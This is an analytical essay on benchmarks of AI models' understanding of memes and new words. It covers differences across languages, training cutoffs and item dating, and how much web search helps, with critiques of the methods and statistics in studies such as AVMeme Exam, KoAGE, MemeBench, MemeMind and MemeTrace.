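A benchmark's mix of languages also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.5 are almost tied overall, but Opus leads by 7.6 points on English and trails by 4.1 on Chinese. A benchmark with more English memes would have put Opus clearly ahead.

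AVMeme Exam covers more languages but has far fewer clips in some of them. The table gives accuracy on the main set with sound and picture. Clip counts are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

| Language | Clips | Gemini 3 Pro, high thinking | Gemini 3 Pro, low thinking | Qwen3-Omni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 64 | 92.2 | 84.4 | 51.6 |
| English | 255 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 61.2 |
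| Chinese | 189 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 49 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Persian | 41 | 56.1 | 46.3 | 37.5 |

Jiang and colleagues describe Japanese, Korean and Persian as harder for models than English and Chinese, and suggest that models are generally weak in lesser-known languages. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.2% on Japanese, and Qwen3-Omni did better on Korean than on any other language tested, which doesn't fit that account. If scores depended only on how much text is online in each language, both models should score highest on English.

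Some of the pattern is noise. Gemini's Japanese score rose by 7.8 points from the low thinking level to the higher one because it got five more clips right. At the low level, it scored higher on English than on Japanese. With 64 clips, a score of 92.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 97%, which includes the English score. For Persian the range is about 41% to 70%, so Gemini's weakness there is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

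The choice of clips could account for much of the rest. One of the Japanese clips is a line from *Death Note*, a series that fans discuss in many languages, so a model could learn about it almost entirely from English pages. More of the Persian clips may be famous mainly among Persian speakers. If so, the difference is partly between international and local memes, and a clip's language doesn't indicate which kind it is.

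### Chinese phrases and their origins

*Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses memes without pictures. Its dataset, CHIME, contains 1,458 Chinese phrases from a website where users explain memes to each other. One of them is "treetree", which people use to describe crunchy food. It began with a livestreamer whose pronunciation of the Chinese word for "crunchy" sounded like the English "tree tree".

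Seven models from 2024 gave each phrase's meaning, its origin and an example of its use. People rated the answers for 240 phrases. DeepSeek-V3 did best on meaning, with raters judging its explanations completely accurate 73.6% of the time. The best score on origin was only 35.9%, from GLM-4-Plus. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on meaning and 18.5% on origin. The models often named the wrong source or gave a vague one such as "social media".

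The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Not every phrase has a known origin, and judging by the percentages, people apparently rated the origins of only about 65 phrases. Most phrases with a known origin are quotations from films, celebrities and public events, and the models also found the meanings of these quotations hard. A fairer comparison would use the same roughly 65 phrases for both scores.

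A reader can understand some references without knowing their origin. Someone can use "treetree" correctly without having heard of the livestreamer it came from, but the joke in a quotation may depend on who said it and when. A test should require knowledge of the origin only when the joke depends on it, or else score that knowledge separately as a question of fact.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether models could use the phrases, by asking them to fill a blank in a sentence with one of five similar memes. DeepSeek-V3 got 80.9% and GPT-4o 73.4%, while three people averaged 88.6% on a sample of the questions. Puns that swap in similar-sounding characters were the hardest for the models. GPT-4o got 54.9% of those right, and people got 88.3%. A later benchmark, PunMemeCN, is devoted to pun memes.

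When the prompt included the meaning of all five options, GPT-4o's score rose to 89.6% and DeepSeek-V3's to 89.7%. This is a cleaner experiment than giving a model a note about one meme, because explaining every option doesn't directly reveal the answer. The result suggests that the models mostly lacked the meanings and could choose well once they had them.

Two models from Chinese companies led on these phrases, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 45.7% on meaning. A developer's nationality does not reliably predict what its model knows. In MemeBridge, the two Chinese models also scored very differently from each other on American memes.

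### Designing a test for several cultures

Contributors should come from the community that uses the memes, and preferably still belong to it. The people who collected clips for AVMeme Exam grew up in many countries, but they work at universities and companies in the United States and Britain. A contributor who left Iran ten years ago may know the classic memes but not the ones people there share now. Several native readers should also check each entry. If only one person on the project knows a language, a bad question is likely to go unnoticed, and the resulting errors will be attributed to the model.

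To compare languages, a tester needs to match the memes on fame as well as subject. One way is to ask a sample of native readers whether they have seen each meme, as Jiang and colleagues did with their human participants, and then select memes with similar recognition rates in each language. The sets also have to be large enough. If a model's true scores were 80% in one language and 70% in the other, a test would need nearly 300 memes per language to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

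When native readers give more than one sensible explanation, the tester can write a checklist for each and pass an answer that fully satisfies any one of them. Accepting a mix of items from different checklists would reward an explanation that nobody holds. Wang and colleagues' validation of MemeBench allowed for multiple readings more simply, by letting the person who settled conflicts revise a reference to include another well-supported reading. A common reading among outsiders shouldn't count as correct just because it's common, but a tester might record it separately, particularly for an assistant that has to warn people how a joke may come across abroad.

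For judgements such as whether a meme is hateful, merging the labels of five countries into one majority label would hide the disagreement that Bui and colleagues found. It's better to report a model's agreement with each country separately, along with how often two groups of annotators from that country agree with each other. A model that matches Indian labels on 65% of memes is doing badly if two groups of Indian annotators agree on 90%, but rather well if they agree on 70%.

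Finally, evaluators should break down results by community as well as by language. Spanish memes from Mexico and Spain may require quite different knowledge, as may English memes from a football forum and a programming forum. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, organises its questions by 16 regions for a similar reason. Even a region can be too coarse for memes. One clip in AVMeme Exam is a Finnish folk song that became famous when somebody paired it with a looping animation of a Japanese anime character twirling a leek. The model has to name the character's voice actor. A wrong answer would lower its score on Finnish, although the missing fact is about Japanese anime.

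## Testing with memes newer than the model

A meme test covers memes from the period when it was collected. Xie and colleagues took the phrases in CHIME from explanations that users wrote between August 2020 and September 2024, and kept only phrases that at least one of five annotators recognised. The usage notes in AVMeme Exam give each clip's meaning as of late 2025. A model released in 2027 could do well on both tests without knowing any memes from 2026, and it would then be a poor guide to what people are sharing or what will spread next.

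Fixed tests also become less reliable over time because some memes change meaning, which makes their reference explanations wrong, and because later models may have trained on the answers. Even if the answers stay out of the training data, a fixed test tends to get easier because people keep writing about its memes after its release. A new model may therefore score higher than an old one because it understands memes better, or only because the memes in the test are better documented.

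The remedy is to give each model memes from before and after its training cutoff and score the two groups separately. No published test appears to do this for image memes. The best example of this method tests new Korean words and includes no images.

### Dating the items and the models

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a benchmark released in October 2026, collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions and tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. A reader can guess some of the words, such as one that means "highball tribe", from their parts. Others are as opaque as an unfamiliar meme, such as "gapbunssa", which means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words.

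The first step is to date each item by its first attested use. Kim and colleagues took the year from a dated source, such as an annual report on new words, where they had one. Otherwise they looked for the earliest use with the right meaning in their collection of documents or in the top 200 search results. These dates were within a year of lexicographers' dates for 90% of the words they could check. The method tends to date words too late, because there may be earlier uses that the search missed. When the researchers searched 1,000 results instead of 200 for a sample of words, they found an earlier use for about 15%. Such errors put some older words in the post-cutoff group, which can make a model look better at new words than it is.

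A tester should date a meme by the newest thing a reader has to know to understand it, whether that is the template, a person or an event. The date of the post is often misleading. Someone may have written a caption for the Drake template yesterday, but the convention behind it is years old. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of the 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their cutoffs as on the rest, probably because questions from a new document can still test old knowledge.

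The second step is to find each model's training cutoff, which developers don't always publish. Of the four 2026 models in *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of models' research ideas, only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a stated cutoff. When a developer gave no cutoff, Kim and colleagues used the month of release. This keeps words the model saw in training out of the post-cutoff group, but it puts some words the model never saw into the pre-cutoff group, which lowers the score there. *Reconstruction* (2026), another benchmark of research ideas, instead estimated a missing cutoff as 116 days before release, the shortest known gap for Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The gap can be much longer. Kim and colleagues list Gemini 3 Flash as coming out 11 months after its cutoff and GPT-5.6 Sol five months after.

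Since neither date is exact, it's safer to leave out items close to the boundary. *ECP-Bench* (2026), which tests models on promoting entertainment, compares the same two groups of content for every model, one from before December 2023 and one from 2026. For the Korean words, the boundary seems to matter little. Proprietary models (those that companies offer only as a service) with published cutoffs averaged 11.5% on post-cutoff words and 10.1% on words that first appeared at least a year after the cutoff.

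The last step is to score the two groups separately, with enough items in each. Few items are newer than a new model's cutoff. ORQA had only three for GPT-5.4, while Kim and colleagues had 82 words for GPT-5.6 Sol and 590 for the much older GPT-4o. The newer items may also be harder or easier than the older ones. When IdeaTaste split its papers at Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cutoff, one of its two scores was higher on the newer papers, but the human comparison rose too, so the difference probably came from the papers themselves. A meme tester could check for this by having people who follow memes closely answer both groups.

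### Remembering a word and working it out

Kim and colleagues asked models to define a word from the word alone, define it from the word and one example sentence, or choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence. A model from a different company marked the definitions, and the table counts only those marked fully correct. Each cell gives the percentage correct for words from before the model's cutoff, then for words from after it.

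| | Word alone | With one sentence | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 proprietary models, average | 34.7 / 11.1 | 51.7 / 31.2 | 91.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 92.8 / 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.9 / 0.1 | 6.7 / 5.3 | 71.1 / 63.1 |
| 8 open models, average | 11.1 / 1.1 | 31.4 / 15.3 | 76.5 / 59.8 |

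A model given only the word has to remember it or guess its meaning from its parts. The proprietary models' 11.1% on post-cutoff words seems to come mostly from guessing. They defined 19.5% of the post-cutoff words whose parts reveal the meaning most clearly, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones. A meme that depends on an unfamiliar person or event is more like the opaque words, so a model would probably do very badly on new memes of that kind unless the picture or caption helped.

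Giving models an example sentence raises their post-cutoff score from 11.1% to 31.2%. They can therefore work out some new words from how people use them, though they still fail to define about two-thirds. The higher score is less certain, because the judge agreed with a human rater on 72% of the definitions written with a sentence, compared with 91% of those written from the word alone.

A meme's caption shows how its template is used, much as an example sentence does for a word. To separate memory from inference, a tester could first show the model a new template without a caption and ask how people use it. The tester could then show one captioned example and ask the model to explain another.

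The gap in the models' knowledge of new words is hard to see in the multiple-choice scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo could define only about one in a thousand of the words from after its cutoff, yet it chose correctly 63.1% of the time. The proprietary models chose correctly for 85.9% of the words that they couldn't define. A model can use the rest of the sentence to rule out options, and one of the three wrong options was too easy to rule out. That option was an expression that the researchers had rejected as not being a new word, and the models chose it in only 8.9% of their wrong answers.

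A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a rough idea of the meaning. With an example sentence, the proprietary models gave a fully correct definition 50.3% of the time and at least a partly correct one 80.6% of the time, on 1,225 words that appeared in both tasks. They chose the right option for 90.4% of the same words. Most of the gap between the two tasks therefore comes from definitions that were only partly correct.

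The instructions differed too. The definition prompt included an instruction to answer "don't know" instead of guessing, and such answers counted as wrong. The multiple-choice prompt only had an instruction to choose the best option. A cautious model would score lower on definitions for this reason alone, so a tester should report how often each model declines to answer.

Kim and colleagues also let three models search the web for words newer than their cutoffs. Fully correct definitions rose from 23% to 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 15% to 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An example sentence helped each model much less, raising the scores to 42%, 42% and 17%, respectively. Of the 46 words new to all three models, there were nine that none of them could define correctly even with search.

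These results may somewhat overstate how much search helps. For words collected from the web, the researchers had a model write the reference definition from evidence that included search results. A model being tested may find the same pages when it searches for the word and repeat the same account, whether or not it is right. Words are also easier to search for than image memes, because someone looking up an image meme may not know what it is called.

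### Words from the year of the cutoff

A model's knowledge becomes incomplete before its cutoff. Kim and colleagues analyzed five models and found that each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. This range, which they call a striking regularity, partly reflects the choice of models, since Solar Pro 4 defined just 1.1% of the words from its cutoff year.

Early cutoff dates also exaggerate the finding. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all have cutoffs in January or February, so most words from their cutoff years appeared after the cutoff. GPT-5 is more informative because its cutoff is in September 2024. It defined 29.9% of the words from 2024, which is closer to its 21.2% on post-cutoff words than to its 51.2% on pre-cutoff words.

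Two things probably explain why models know so few recent words. Recent words have had little time to appear in text, so they may appear only a few times in a model's training data. They may also be rarer in the first place, because a list of this year's new words includes many that will never catch on.

Comparing models on the same words helps separate these effects, because a word's lasting popularity is then the same for every model. The table shows the percentage of words that three OpenAI models could define from the word alone, grouped by year of first attested use. The figures combine Kim and colleagues' results for words from annual reports and from the web. The reports end in 2024, so the last two columns contain only words from the web.

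| Model and cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, October 2023 | 34 | 21 | 18 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, September 2024 | 67 | 52 | 54 | 39 | 30 | 23 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, February 2026 | 71 | 61 | 61 | 48 | 47 | 42 | 26 |
| Number of words | 558 | 361 | 462 | 416 | 279 | 183 | 153 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5 by 4 points on words from 2020, 17 on words from 2024, and 19 on words from 2025. On words from 2026, at least half of which are newer than both models' cutoffs, the lead shrinks to 2 points. This is good evidence that the later cutoff itself helps, because if GPT-5.6 Sol were simply better at Korean, it should have kept a larger lead on the 2026 words too.

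GPT-5.6 Sol defines 71% of the words from 2020 but only 42% of those from 2025, even though all of them appeared before its training cutoff. Part of the reason seems to be that text using a new word takes time to accumulate. GPT-5's cutoff came at least eight months after the words from 2023 appeared, but GPT-5.6 Sol still does 9 points better on them, about twice its lead on words from 2020. The difference between those two leads is small, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol still does much worse on words from 2023 than on words from 2020, even though its cutoff came more than two years after the 2023 words appeared.

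Rarity probably explains some of what remains. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that had appeared in the news since 2020. Most of the models were released after most of the words appeared, but average scores on most tasks were only about 30 to 50 out of 100. Lee and colleagues conclude that the cutoff can't be the only cause and suggest that new words are infrequent. They also found many health and welfare terms, which they attribute to the Covid-19 pandemic. Because the press wrote so much about the pandemic, words from 2020 may be unusually well documented, which would make later years look worse.

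Kim and colleagues counted each word's mentions in their own documents. Both a word's age and its number of mentions predicted whether models could define it. Among words with similar numbers of mentions, each additional year of age was associated with about 3.5 more points. But those documents aren't the models' training data, so some of the apparent effect of age may come from text the researchers couldn't count.

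A meme test shouldn't treat all memes from before the model's training cutoff as one group. A tester who compares famous memes of the 2010s with memes from last month will find a large drop in scores, but much of that drop might also appear between the 2010s and the year before the cutoff. Reporting scores by year would show how much of the drop happens at the cutoff.

### Recent clips and news photographs

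When Jiang and colleagues broke down AVMeme Exam results by year, accuracy across models peaked on clips from 1980 to 2000 and was lower on older clips and on those from after 2020. They suggest that the clips from 1980 to 2000 have circulated most often online, so training data covers them best.

This doesn't test the effect of the cutoff, though it looks like the Korean pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, has a cutoff of January 2025, so it could have been trained on most material from the early 2020s. The kinds of clip probably also differ between periods. Among the examples that Jiang and colleagues print, those from 1980 to 2000 are a line from *Star Wars* and Rick Astley's song. The newest is a crude TikTok catchphrase from 2025, and models are asked for its most likely purpose. The annotators describe the phrase as often meaningless, so the question would be hard however old the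 phrase was. Comparing only film lines, or only songs, across years would be fairer.

The closest thing to a test with dated images is *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which uses news photographs, video frames and figures from scientific papers. It collected material from April 2024 to early May 2025 and tested models on 1,500 images. For each image, one question asks the model to identify something, such as a person, place or event, and another asks for further facts about the story behind it.

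Without searching, GPT-4.1 scored 27.0% on the identification questions about the news images and 5.2% on the further questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.0% and 4.4%. Models can often identify something in a recent photograph because it existed long before the picture was taken. GPT-4.1 named about half of the organisations in the news images but only 15% of the events. Similarly, if a new meme shows a long-famous celebrity, naming the celebrity would be little evidence that the model is up to date.

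Fu and colleagues present their material as newer than the models, but April 2024 is earlier than every cutoff they list, and they don't split the results at each model's cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, although its cutoff is seven months later. The researchers also removed every question that at least two of four models, including these two, could answer. This would have removed many questions about events the models had learned about in training. The low scores therefore show that the remaining questions are hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from recency.

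### Old memes with new meanings

A model may at least notice that it doesn't recognise a new meme. An old meme with a new meaning is trickier, because the model can recognise the meme and confidently give its outdated meaning.

Astley released "Never Gonna Give You Up" as a love song in 1987, about twenty years before people began sending disguised links to it as a prank. Jiang and colleagues list the clip under 1987, which is the right year for the song, but they describe its later use as a prank. If a tester split the clips at a cutoff by the listed dates, any meme whose original came before the cutoff and whose new use began after it would be wrongly grouped with the older memes.

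Current models have had years to learn about this prank, so it can't show whether a model keeps up with changes. Testing that would require a meme whose meaning changed after the model's training cutoff. Kim and colleagues left existing words that had gained new meanings out of their collection because the new meanings are hard to date. Anyone can check when a new word first appears, but a new meaning spreads gradually, and the old one may remain in use.

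Their results still contain a related error. "Taco trade" is a joke from 2025 about investors who expect US President Donald Trump to back down from his tariff threats. "TACO" stands for "Trump always chickens out". Kim and colleagues report that models can mistake the acronym for the established word that looks the same. A model that has learned only the food meaning could easily generate a plausible but false story about trade with Mexico.

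It is unclear whether telling a model about a new meaning would be enough to correct it. Kim and colleagues asked models how Korean words had been formed, for instance by abbreviation or by joining two words. Adding the definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 points on post-cutoff words but only 3.3 on pre-cutoff ones. They take this as a sign that models keep using their earlier analysis of a familiar word. A simpler explanation is that a definition adds little if the model can already define the word. Among pre-cutoff words, adding the definition raised accuracy by 5.3 points when the model could not define the word and by 0.2 when it had defined it correctly.

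A direct test could use pairs of posts with the same meme, one from before its meaning changed and one from after. The tester would give the model each post with its date, ask what the poster meant, and score the two answers as a pair, as with the original and altered Drake memes. The tester could leave out posts from the period when both meanings were common, to avoid disputes over exactly when the meaning changed. Repeating the test with a short note about the new meaning would then show whether the model just didn't know the new meaning or couldn't stop applying the old one.

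## Testing models that can search

A model may be able to explain an unfamiliar meme with retrieval, which means searching the web or a database and giving the results to the model before it answers. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval helps greatly with new Korean words, but a model can search for a word directly, whereas with a picture it first has to work out what to search for.

The MemeBench hamster with the badly drawn trident imitates the Yellow Wind Sage, a video game character. A search for "hamster holding a trident" would probably find pictures of hamsters, even though the description is accurate. A search for the character's name would find the game, the battle and the line he shouts, which is most of the explanation. But a model that can name the character often knows the rest already. Search is therefore most useful when the name can come from something other than the model's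 memory, such as a phrase in the caption, an image search, or a database that links descriptions to characters.

An image search can lead a model to the right answer or to a wrong one. In one example from *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), a system that answers questions about pictures by searching, an image search identified the Evil Queen from *Snow White*, and text searches then confirmed that Gal Gadot plays her in the new film. In another, the picture suggested only songwriting in general, and the image search returned general pages on the subject. The system then found Taylor Swift's induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame, but the right answer was Ben Peters. A meme can mislead a search in the same way if its picture shows one thing and the joke refers to another, as with the hamster and the Sage.

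### Finding the name first

For MemeBench, Wang and colleagues built a system that tries to settle the name before it searches the web. It works as follows.

1. The model copies out the meme's text, writes a short description, guesses who or what the meme refers to, and suggests some search queries. It also states its confidence in each guess.
2. A program compares the text, the description and the more confident guesses with CultureBase, a database of about 5,000 characters, works and other cultural entities. The entries come from Know Your Meme and Moegirl, a Chinese encyclopedia of anime, comics and games. The program keeps up to five entries that are similar enough in meaning.
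3. It turns each entry into a query made up of the name, the source work and the words "meme origin". It combines these with the model's own queries, up to a limit of five, and runs them on a web search service.
4. The model receives the original picture and the search results, and writes its explanation.

Each database entry describes what the character looks like, so a model with no prior knowledge of the Yellow Wind Sage could still find him by describing a rat-like creature with a trident. The search might fail if the model described him as a hamster instead. The database only helps to write the queries, and the final explanation draws on the picture and the web results.

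For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a generic search that skips the database. It has the same five-query limit and otherwise works the same way, so any difference in the results should come from the queries the database contributes. The table gives the percentage of memes that each of four models explained successfully. MemeBench counts an answer as successful only if it passes all four layers.

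| Model | No search | Generic search | Guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 14.5 | 17.7 | 19.7 |

Guided search beat generic search by 2.0 to 3.7 points. For Gemini, generic search made almost no difference, perhaps because Gemini already had most of the information its own queries could find. The advantage of guided search presumably depends on how many of the 2,072 entities in MemeBench are in the database, so it might be smaller for memes about subjects that Moegirl and Know Your Meme cover less well.

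With guided search, Gemini still scored about 19 points lower than people, who scored 83.0% on a sample of the memes. Its identity score rose from 74.6% to 80.3%, compared with 94.0% for people. Finding the right name is still a problem for the best of these models, even with a database built for the purpose.

### Repaired and broken answers

A net gain of a few points can hide much larger changes in both directions. Gemini failed 39.7% of the memes without search, and guided search repaired 26.5% of those failures. It also broke 11.5% of the answers that had passed. As shares of the whole benchmark, that gives

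0.265 × 39.7 − 0.115 × 60.3 ≈ 10.5 − 6.9 = 3.6 points.

In other words, Gemini gained about 132 memes and lost about 87. Qwen3-VL 235B looks much worse by these rates, with only 9.2% of failures repaired and 18.1% of passes broken. Yet its net gain was larger:

0.092 × 85.5 − 0.181 × 14.5 ≈ 7.9 − 2.6 = 5.2 points (before rounding).

Qwen had about 1,071 failures to repair and only 182 passes to lose, so it gained about 99 memes and lost about 33.

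Wang and colleagues divide the repair rate by the damage rate to measure how well a model keeps the passes it already had, but they caution that this ratio does not measure net gain. With guided search, the ratio is 2.31 for Gemini and 0.50 for Qwen. Gains and losses cancel out when the ratio equals a model's passes divided by its failures, which is 1.52 for Gemini and 0.17 for Qwen. Gemini's ratio of 1.57 with generic search is therefore barely above break-even, while Qwen's 0.50 with guided search means it gained three memes for each one it lost. Across the 26 models, guided search gave a ratio above 1 only for the seven with the highest reasoning scores. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, since stronger models need a higher ratio to break even.

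Many answers also changed with the think-aloud prompt, which involves no search, so search shouldn't be blamed for all the broken answers. Gemini broke nearly as many passes with that prompt as with guided search, and the other three models broke more: 16.8% against 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17.7% against 14.1% for Kimi, and 29.7% against 18.1% for Qwen. Many of the repairs are probably accidental too. The net gain is more trustworthy than either count, because random changes should roughly cancel out in it.

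Gemini would have scored about 71% if it had kept the better of its two answers, with and without search, for every meme. Choosing that well would require the answer key, but a system can check whether the two answers disagree. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested a check of this kind on questions about ordinary photographs. When the retrieved documents were misleading, the check made answers more accurate but left more questions unanswered.

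### Worse seeing or less description

Visual scores were lower with search than without it in all eight comparisons. The table shows the change in points from the standard prompt and includes the think-aloud prompt as a control.

| Model | Think-aloud prompt, no search | Generic search | Guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −2.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
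| Kimi K2.5 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | −2.9 | −6.8 | −9.0 |

Guided search lowered the visual scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi by only three to five memes, less than the think-aloud prompt did. Those drops are too small to need an explanation, but Gemini's and especially Qwen's are larger.

Wang and colleagues looked at answers that went from pass to fail, and suggest that the retrieved text displaces details from the picture. The model may be seeing less of the picture or only describing less of it. The visual checklist covers what an answer mentions, and a model given several pages about the Yellow Wind Sage may well write about him and leave out the wooden cabin behind the hamster.

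Some evidence suggests that retrieved text can also interfere with how models use a picture. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, tested models on factual questions about pictures and gave them relevant, accurate text. The models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the text, and the share of their attention that went to the picture fell by 12.1% to 41.1%. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next step of the computation. Some fall is inevitable, because the weights must add up to one and a longer input has more parts to share them. But the remaining attention also moved from the relevant part of the picture towards the background. Adjusting the weights to restore attention to the picture corrected up to 74.68% of the failures, which is good evidence that attention was part of the cause.

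Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, found a similar loss of focus, mainly in small medical models, but the loss was just as great when the model answered correctly as when it answered incorrectly. They conclude that many of the correct answers were lucky. However, the model may often not need to look at the picture as closely once it has the right text.

For MemeBench, I suspect Gemini's visual score fell mostly because it left out details, since its other three scores rose. Qwen may have had trouble using both sources. A tester could check by asking about the missing details afterwards, with the search results still in the prompt. If the model can then describe what is behind the hamster, it had recognized that detail but left it out of its first answer. If the aim is just to stop search from lowering the visual score, the model could describe the picture before it searches and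 keep that description in its final answer.

### Learning how to search

*MemeMind*, which appeared in August 2026 and shares several authors with MemeBench, tries to improve how a model searches. It leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instructions for three tools: text search, image search, and a tool that crops part of the picture for closer inspection.

The system develops these instructions on 100 memes that have reference explanations. The model tries to explain each meme eight times using the tools. If all eight attempts fail, the system uses the reference to work out what evidence a good explanation would need. It then runs real searches for that evidence and keeps a record of them only if the results support the explanation. GPT-5 turns the successful records into general instructions, which the system checks for names and answers copied from particular memes. In the test,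 the model gets the instructions and the tools but no references.

The memes come from MemeX, a set of 1,000 memes mostly about anime, comics and games. GPT-5 scores each explanation out of 15.

| Model and memes | Original prompt | Worked examples added | Best rival method | MemeMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, non-English | 5.68 | 7.46 | 8.62 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, English | 5.85 | 7.65 | 8.82 | 9.53 |
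| Qwen3-VL 30B, non-English | 3.92 | 4.79 | 7.01 | 8.55 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, English | 4.05 | 5.00 | 7.25 | 8.78 |

The smaller model more than doubled its score and nearly caught up with the larger one. All of these versions could search, so the gains came from better instructions, not web access. For the larger model, adding a few worked examples to the prompt produced about half of the improvement.

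One of the test memes shows why instructions matter. It is a Chinese meme about what someone would do with superpowers on the first, second and third day. The pictures show Superman, then Homelander, the murderous superhero from the series *The Boys*, and then Cao Shaolin, a villain from the 2016 film *Call of Heroes* who kills on a whim. With the original prompt, the model guessed from their faces that the last two were the actors Tom Welling and Andy Lau. Image searches contradicted both guesses. The model then searched for "superpower decay meme Chinese", which found the meme's format but neither of the missing names.

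With the learned instructions, the model searched for each panel separately and treated the names as provisional. Image search confirmed Homelander. It did not confirm who the last man was, but it found a phrase associated with him, "I don't eat beef", and a text search for those exact words led to Cao Shaolin. The model could then explain the meme as a progression from heroism to tyranny to senseless violence. An odd quotation is often a better search query than a description, because few unrelated pages contain it. The smaller model's searches increased only from 3.79 to 4.22 per meme as the instructions developed, so much of the benefit probably came from better queries.

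The instructions may also raise scores without any searching. The system developed them using references and a judge's feedback, so a model could learn from them what a high-scoring answer contains. Testing the same instructions with the tools switched off would show how much of the gain remains.

Another concern is that GPT-5 drafted the references for experts to correct, edited the instructions and judged the answers. The methods ranked the same when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. GPT-5 gave slightly higher scores with instructions edited by Gemini 3 Flash than with its own (8.61 against 8.55), so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own editing. These checks can't rule out an effect from GPT-5's drafts, because every judge compared the answers with the same references.

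### Tracing where a meme came from

*MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) sets a broader task, with content moderators in mind. Its system writes a report on a meme under 11 headings, including its meaning, origin, spread, audience and possible harms. The system first looks for similar memes in a local copy of 21,305 Know Your Meme entries. If a model decides the evidence is insufficient, the system searches by image and then by text, and can refine its text queries for up to five rounds. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, makes these decisions and writes the report. A report takes 111 seconds and costs about 13 cents on average.

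The researchers compared these reports with ones GPT-4o wrote without searching. On 100 memes, search raised the average correctness rating from 4.205 to 4.843 out of 5, and the average informativeness rating from 4.050 to 4.838. Search helped more with the facts than these averages suggest, because they include several headings that need little research, such as emotional impact. Informativeness rose by about 1.5 points for the meme's meaning and 1.4 for its origin, but only 0.4 for its visual structure.

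Many of the memes concern events from 2024 and 2025, which GPT-4o could not have learned about in training. One shows Donald Trump negotiating with a penguin in the Oval Office. MemeTrace connected it to the tariff Trump announced in April 2025 on the Heard and McDonald Islands, uninhabited islands where penguins live. Without search, GPT-4o mostly paraphrased the dialogue. This is an advantage of search, but a model with a later training cutoff might have known about the tariff without it.

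The three main raters were on the research team. They didn't know which system had written each report, but they could probably guess often, since MemeTrace's reports contain more dates and names. Two outside volunteers therefore rated reports on 20 of the memes again, and also rated GPT-4o with its ordinary web search. The table gives their scores.

| System | Informativeness | Correctness | Average |
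| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without search | 3.877 | 4.050 | 3.964 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 4.607 | 4.582 | 4.594 |
| MemeTrace | 4.800 | 4.780 | 4.790 |

Ordinary web search achieved about three-quarters of MemeTrace's improvement. The remaining gain is probably real, since MemeTrace scored higher on 18 of the 20 memes, but it is only 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

The team's own raters had given the same 20 memes almost the same averages as the outside raters, 3.961 without search and 4.853 for MemeTrace, so there is little sign that they favoured their system in this comparison. Their other ratings are harder to explain. When Shao and colleagues removed any one of MemeTrace's three sources, its average fell to between 4.23 and 4.39, lower than the outside raters gave GPT-4o with plain web search, even though MemeTrace still had two sources. I would be cautious about using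 those figures to decide how much each source contributes.

### What a search test measures

In a closed-book test, the model has to identify what the meme refers to from its training alone. The score on a search test also depends on whether the model recognises what information it lacks, chooses a useful query, picks out the right page among misleading ones, and uses what it finds. Search tests are closer to how people use an assistant that can search, but they are a weaker measure of the model's background knowledge. Their scores also depend on the search engine, so models being compared should use the same one.

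Even so, a high score on a search test may mostly reflect questions the model could answer without searching. Gemini explained about 801 MemeBench memes with guided search, including about 669 that it had already explained without it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found a similar problem with BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. With no tools and four attempts per question, one model answered 44.5% correctly. When models did search, more than half of their queries were based on their own guesses rather than information they had found.

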